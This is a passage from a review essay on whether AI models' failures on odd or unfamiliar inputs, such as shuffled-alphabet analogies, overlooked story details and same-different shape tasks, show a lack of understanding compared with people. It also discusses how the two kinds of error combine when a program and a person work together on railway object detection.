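Lewis and Mitchell reply that the task requires knowing which letter comes next, not numbering the letters. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly when they asked for it directly. Millière and Rathkopf answer that people also have to keep track of steps but can easily look back at the alphabet, so the same demand may hinder only the model. Counting is a plausible obstacle when the step is two letters, but much less so when it is one, because GPT-4 could name the next letter.

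Lewis and Mitchell also found a failure that counting doesn't explain. In a digit matrix, the solver fills in the missing entry of a three-by-three grid. GPT-4 scored 81% and people 72% when the gap was in the bottom right corner, where it had always been in the original test. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48% and people scored 77%. Moving the gap requires no extra counting, and GPT-4 correctly located it in all nine grids used to check this. However, the prompt again asked for only a brief answer, so GPT-4 might have done better if it could have reasoned in writing.

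Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five recent models on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles. With steps of two letters, GPT-5.4 got 97% right and GLM-5.3 got 29.5%, while the people Webb and colleagues had tested got 51.5%. The other three models also beat people. Language models as a group therefore don't lack this ability, though some still do poorly. More reasoning helped: on puzzles with one-letter steps, GPT-5.4 rose from 89% at its lowest reasoning setting to 99% at its highest.

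These figures don't show how well people could do if they tried hard. Webb and colleagues' participants earned a flat $3 and solved six puzzles each in at most ten minutes.

Some of the lowest scores may also reflect how the researchers defined a correct answer. Suppose b f g h i becomes e f g h i, and the solver must change h i r k l in the same way. The intended rule is to repair the sequence, which gives h i j k l. But "replace the first letter with e" fits the example just as well and gives e i r k l. In the study by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 with code failed all 20 puzzles of this type, but 16 of its answers followed another valid rule. People make such errors too. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, so Qwen3.8's score of 3% on the version of these puzzles with two-letter steps doesn't necessarily mean it couldn't find a rule.

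### Familiar wording

A model that has seen a test's original wording starts from a score that is too high, which exaggerates how much unexpected content lowers it. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked for this by turning 100 problems from a popular arithmetic test into templates and filling in new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the new versions. The researchers suspect that some of the originals were in the training data. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o, so familiarity doesn't affect all models equally.

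A fair test uses rewritten versions of both the ordinary problems and the ones with unexpected content. If a model scores 90% on the old problems, 84% on rewritten ones and 80% on rewritten ones with an irrelevant fact added, the fact accounts for only 4 of the 10 points lost.

Unusual material also becomes familiar once researchers publish it. The shuffled alphabet that Long and colleagues used has been online with its puzzles since 2023, and recent models may have trained on them. Webb and colleagues tried a second, new alphabet on GPT-4 and got nearly the same scores. Long and colleagues used only the old one, so testing GPT-5.4 on a newly shuffled alphabet would be a simple and worthwhile check on its 97% score.

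### Overlooked details in stories

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MixRea*, set out to test language models for inattentional blindness with 2,246 multiple-choice questions about short stories. Each question asks openly about one thing, while the story contains a detail that also affects the answer. Suppose a story mentions that Ana has hurt her ankle, and the question is what she would do if she wanted to save money. Each option combines two events. The shares in the last column follow from the error rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 21 models tested:

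| Type of option | Invented example | Chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the question and the detail | Ana takes the bus and asks for a seat | 67.9% |
| Fits the question, contradicts the detail | Ana takes the bus and stands all the way | 14.1% |
| Fits the question, unrelated to the detail | Ana takes the bus and buys an umbrella | 9.4% |
| Fits the detail, not the question | Ana takes a taxi and rests her foot | 8.6% |

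Cai and colleagues treat the 9.4% as cases where the model ignored the detail. The true share could be quite different, because a model that overlooked Ana's ankle could just as easily have her stand on the bus or guess the right option.

They also report that Gemini answered every question about a story correctly for only 42.8% of the stories, and conclude that models reason inconsistently. Stories had 3.34 questions on average. A model with an independent 67.9% chance of getting each question right would answer all of them correctly for less than 30% of stories with three or four questions. The 42.8% therefore doesn't show more inconsistency than the overall error rate would produce.

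Two of their other results suggest that overlooking the detail is only part of the problem. Even when the prompt stated the detail openly, accuracy was well below that for single questions, so the models had trouble combining two requirements even when both were stated. Accuracy fell further when the detail was only in the story, and this second drop is the better evidence of overlooking. The researchers then had models write questions about each sentence of the story before answering, which should have drawn attention to the detail. GPT-4o had got the detail wrong in a third of cases but improved by only 3 points, and no model improved by more than 5.3 points.

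The comparison with the gorilla is also loose. The gorilla is irrelevant to counting passes, but MixRea's instructions ask for the option that best fits both the question and the story, so the detail is part of the task. MixRea is closer to a reading test with clues that are easy to miss. People would probably miss some of them too, but the main results include no human scores. Language models voted on the correct answers, and the researchers reviewed 958 of the questions by hand, so people might reasonably disagree with some of the answers that weren't reviewed.

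*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* included such a check for its radiology texts and points out that MixRea doesn't test whether a model could report the detail it overlooked in the same item. An experimenter could add this check by asking, after the main question, whether anything was wrong with Ana's ankle, and by asking the same about stories in which she is unhurt. People should be able to reread the story before they answer, because the model still has it in the conversation.

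## What matched results show about robustness and understanding

When a model fails on an input that looks easy, critics often conclude that it doesn't understand what it sees or reads. Their argument has this form:

1. The model fails on an odd input.
2. People do not fail on it.
3. Anyone who understood the input would not fail on it.
4. Therefore the model does not understand the input.

The conclusion follows from lines 1 and 3 alone. Line 2 is meant to support line 3 with the example of people, who understand living rooms and supposedly never miss an elephant in one.

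### The argument from failure

When models fail on odd inputs, the oddness is often not the cause. In COOCo, models failed nearly as often on new objects that suited the scene as on those that didn't, so most of the failures on the odd pictures would probably have happened on ordinary ones too.

Whether people fail depends on the conditions. They did well on images that contradict common sense, but most radiologists in one study missed a picture of a gorilla inserted into a chest scan.

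These human misses weaken line 3 the most. The radiologists knew what a gorilla looks like, understood chest scans, and saw the gorilla when the researchers showed them the image again. If failing on an odd input proved a lack of understanding, most of these radiologists wouldn't understand chest scans.

A critic can repair the argument by claiming only that anyone who understood the input would succeed with enough time, a clear view and a direct question. People mostly meet that standard. But the argument then requires models to fail under the same conditions, and few researchers have tested models on misplaced objects that way. The closest result comes from a test with figures hidden in scattered parts, where three recent models found far fewer figures than people did with the same questions. Most of the figures could be found, since in the full human test of *GestaltBench* at least one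 participant solved 107 of the 120 items. Even so, a model that can't recognize an umbrella from its scattered parts may know what an umbrella is for.

### Misses as the price of a strategy

People can understand a scene and still miss a large object in it. Eckstein and colleagues argue that people overlook giant toothbrushes because they give priority to things of about the right size when they search. This habit usually helps, since it lets them dismiss a broom without inspecting it. It seldom causes mistakes, because giant toothbrushes are rare. It may also help people more than it would help a detector, because objects away from the centre of gaze look blurred to people, who can easily mistake them for the target.

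The evidence for this trade-off is indirect, because one group of people missed the giant targets and another group, looking at different pictures, rejected the giant lookalikes. If the same habit causes the misses and helps people reject lookalikes, people who learn to find giant toothbrushes should also start to mistake more brooms for them. The students did miss fewer giant targets towards the end of the experiment, but nobody tested them on lookalikes.

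Some human errors can't be excused this way. *Distinguishing mirror from glass*, a study of how people recognise materials, found images that people systematically get wrong but a simple three-layer network can get right. It concludes that people are not optimal at the task, perhaps because they seldom need to tell the two materials apart.

### When context should change the answer

Expectations can make an observer more accurate overall and still cause nearly all of its errors on odd inputs. Suppose one kitchen sink in 1,000 has a trombone where the tap should be. A quick glimpse gives the impression of a trombone for 90% of trombones and 1.8% of taps. By Bayes' rule, the odds after such an impression are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better the impression fits a trombone:

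$$\frac{P(\text{trombone} \mid \text{glimpse})}{P(\text{tap} \mid \text{glimpse})} = \frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.9}{0.018} = \frac{50}{999} \approx 0.05$$

The chance of a trombone is still only about 5%, so the best answer is "tap". In 100,000 kitchens, an observer who reasons this way misses all 100 trombones and makes no other mistakes. One who ignores the kitchen and trusts the glimpse misses only 10 but mistakes about 1,800 taps for trombones.

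With a longer look, the same prior knowledge should stop mattering. If the impression now occurs for 99.9% of trombones and one tap in 100,000, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of the trombone. The rarity of trombones no longer justifies answering "tap", so an observer who still does is making a mistake.

A test can also make good knowledge look bad by changing how common the odd objects are. If half the sinks in an experiment contain trombones, the odds after a glimpse are 50 to 1 for a trombone. Someone who relies on everyday experience will misidentify every trombone, although the same answers would be correct at home. It's reasonable to expect the observer to adjust after a while, as Eckstein's students seem to have done, but not on the first picture.

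So a drop in accuracy caused by unusual context is a defect if it persists when the object is clear, or long after the observer could have learned that odd objects are common. To test whether a model's drop is a defect, an experimenter can enlarge and sharpen the same objects and see whether the drop shrinks. Some errors look like defects without further testing. For example, the detector stopped reporting a cup when an elephant appeared in the living room, though the elephant is no reason to think the cup has gone.

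The best answer also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an object on a railway track is 100 times worse than a false alarm, a program should raise the alarm when there is a 5% chance that an object is there, even though the track is probably clear.

### Judging whether two shapes are the same

Firestone cited one model failure as a difference from humans that remains when the test is fair. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks, the standard image networks of the time, on puzzles made of simple outlines. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same.

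Firestone considered the usual reasons a gap between people and networks might come from an unfair test. Limits of human eyesight couldn't explain the gap, because people did better than the networks. Both sides chose between the same two answers, and the pictures weren't tailored to people. Ducklings and insects can also manage similar tasks. But he didn't consider past experience, and the larger network that later learned the task had already trained on ordinary photographs.

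That success did not show what the network had learned. A network that had learned what "same" means should do as well on one type of shape as on another. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) reports a 2022 finding by Puebla and Bowers that networks which had learned the task on one type of shape did well on similar-looking shapes but often failed on others, such as arrows.

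Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) got much better transfer in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They further trained a transformer, a newer type of network, that had already learned to match photographs with captions, using pairs of black squiggles. It then scored 97% to 99% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. When they trained the same network on the photographs instead, it scored 100% on new photographs but 50%, or chance, on squiggles. It had probably learned to compare colour or texture, which squiggles don't have. The good result was somewhat fragile, since one of five training runs on squiggles transferred much less well.

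The small networks could learn the task too. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, used the designs that Kim's group had tested, without any earlier training on photographs. Ordinary training again left them near chance on most types of shape. The researchers then changed only the training method, switching to meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that let a network learn any version of a task from a few examples. A six-layer network then reached about 95% on most types of shape left out of its training, though it did worse on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. *Mind the GAP* (2024) describes a different kind of network, which processes a picture as a series of glimpses and performs fairly evenly across 13 unfamiliar sets of shapes.

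Firestone was right that the original networks lacked the ability, and he limited his conclusion to those implementations. A claim that convolutional networks can't acquire the ability would have been wrong.

The leading chat models of late 2025 still did much worse than people on harder versions. On the "find the same" items in *BabyVision* (2026), a test of basic visual skills, people scored 80% and the best of six models, Doubao 1.8, scored 26.5%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 14.7% on these items but 56.3% on "find the different", where people scored 87.5%. These items require telling very similar patterns apart, so the models may have failed to make out the details rather than to compare them.

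### The argument from parity

The reverse argument, that a model must understand what people understand if it matches their accuracy or their errors, fails when it is based on accuracy. Both of Tartaglini's networks were almost perfect on new pictures of the kind they had trained on, but only one had learned a rule that worked for both squiggles and photographs.

The network that failed on squiggles had learned a shortcut, which Geirhos and colleagues define in *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. They suggest that all learning systems, including animals and students, may be prone to shortcuts. Guessing "tap" from the kitchen setting also resembles a shortcut, but an observer who looks again when the evidence is unclear can correct a wrong guess.

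The silhouette test showed that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee similar errors. Athreya and Malladi also found that a model's rank on one visual grouping task was a poor predictor of its rank on another, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. So a model that resembles people on silhouettes may not resemble them when grouping colours.

Shared errors are better evidence than shared accuracy that two observers work in similar ways, but they can also arise because some pictures are too hard for both. If the object is completely hidden in 20 of 100 pictures, any two competent observers will fail on those 20 and succeed on the rest. Their error consistency will be 1, the maximum, however differently they work.

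Images are far more informative when two methods would give different answers on them, as with a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The researchers who studied mirror and glass chose their images on this basis. Even the network they had optimised to resemble people did not match the average human answers on these images as well as individual people did. Randomly chosen images would probably have made the network seem more like people, since *Gloss perception* points out that correlations on such images tend to overestimate how similar people and models are.

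### The dispute over networks as models of human vision

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) applied these objections to a whole field in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They argue that predicting a system well doesn't show that a model works the same way, since a digital clock predicts a mechanical clock perfectly but works completely differently. They were responding to the many researchers who had called neural networks the best models of human object recognition because the networks predict people's errors and the activity of brain cells better than other models do.

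They also describe a demonstration in which researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, so that a network could learn to identify the category from the patch and ignore the object. The researchers then measured whether images that produced similar activity in the network also did so in a monkey's visual cortex. For some placements of the patches, this network matched the monkey as well as normally trained networks did.

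Bowers and colleagues want researchers to run controlled experiments that change one thing at a time, and to stop averaging over conditions. Comparisons of people and models on misplaced objects need the same approach, because two observers can have the same average across usual and unusual scenes even if only one of them does worse in the unusual ones.

The journal published replies along with the article. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) accept many of the failures but call them a snapshot in time. Earlier networks coped badly with distorted images and relied on texture, but some newer ones do not. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe networks as a language for expressing hypotheses, which implies that one network's failure counts only against that network. In *Let's move forward*,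 DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) object that the critics offer no alternative.

In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues deny that they want to abandon networks. The alternative models they offer explain particular findings about human vision, but most can't process a photograph. Whether that disqualifies them depends on whether the aim is to explain human vision or to reproduce what it can do.

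The history of the same-different task supports Wichmann and colleagues' view of what networks can learn to do, but it doesn't show that networks become more like people as they improve. Linsley and Serre (2023) argue in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* that networks' strategies are growing less like people's as networks get larger and more accurate. The evidence on errors is mixed. In 2021, models trained on far more images tended to fail more like people, but the errors of two recent versions of Claude Opus resembled people's less than an earlier version's did.

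### Robustness without understanding

Robustness is how well performance holds up when the input changes. An observer can be robust for reasons unrelated to understanding. For example, unsuitable scenes hardly affected DenseNet because it received little more than the cropped object. A network with that input couldn't detect that a microwave is out of place in a bathroom.

When people only glimpse a picture, they identify objects less accurately in an unsuitable scene, partly because they know what usually belongs there.

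A test of understanding should therefore require more than naming an object. Once a model has found the elephant in the living room, the experimenter can ask whether the elephant belongs there, how it could have got in, and what would happen to the couch if it sat down. The same questions about a toy elephant should get different answers. A model that answers well after someone points to the elephant, but often overlooks it otherwise, has trouble noticing things, which may be a serious problem but won't be solved by more knowledge about elephants.

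### Errors that matter in use

A railway that wants a program to detect objects on its tracks does not need to decide whether the program understands the images. Even if a laboratory comparison with people would be unfair to the program, the trains depend on what it detects in the camera images.

The severity of errors can matter more than their number. A program that misses three sofas a year is worse than staff who miss thirty plastic bags. In the elephant study, calling a chair a couch would rarely matter, while failing to report a large animal could.

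How people and models recover from failures also matters. People adapt when odd objects keep appearing, but Eckstein and colleagues note that most networks of the time did not go on learning after training. A program with fixed weights can miss the same kind of sofa every day, on every camera in the network, until someone updates it. One update can then correct every copy, while each member of staff has to learn separately.

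If the program works alongside a person, it helps if the two fail on different things. Suppose each misses 10% of the objects, and an alarm from either is enough to stop the train. Both miss the same object only 1% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but 5.5% of the time if their error consistency is 0.5. A model with human-like errors may therefore be a better model of human vision but less useful alongside a person. The silhouette results imply that a typical participant and Claude Opus 4.6 would both be wrong on about 17% of the pictures, compared with about 11% for the same person and the less human-like Claude Opus 4.7.

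The second observer also adds false alarms. If the person and the program each raise false alarms on 2% of clear tracks, and never on the same ones, trains will stop unnecessarily on 4% of clear tracks.
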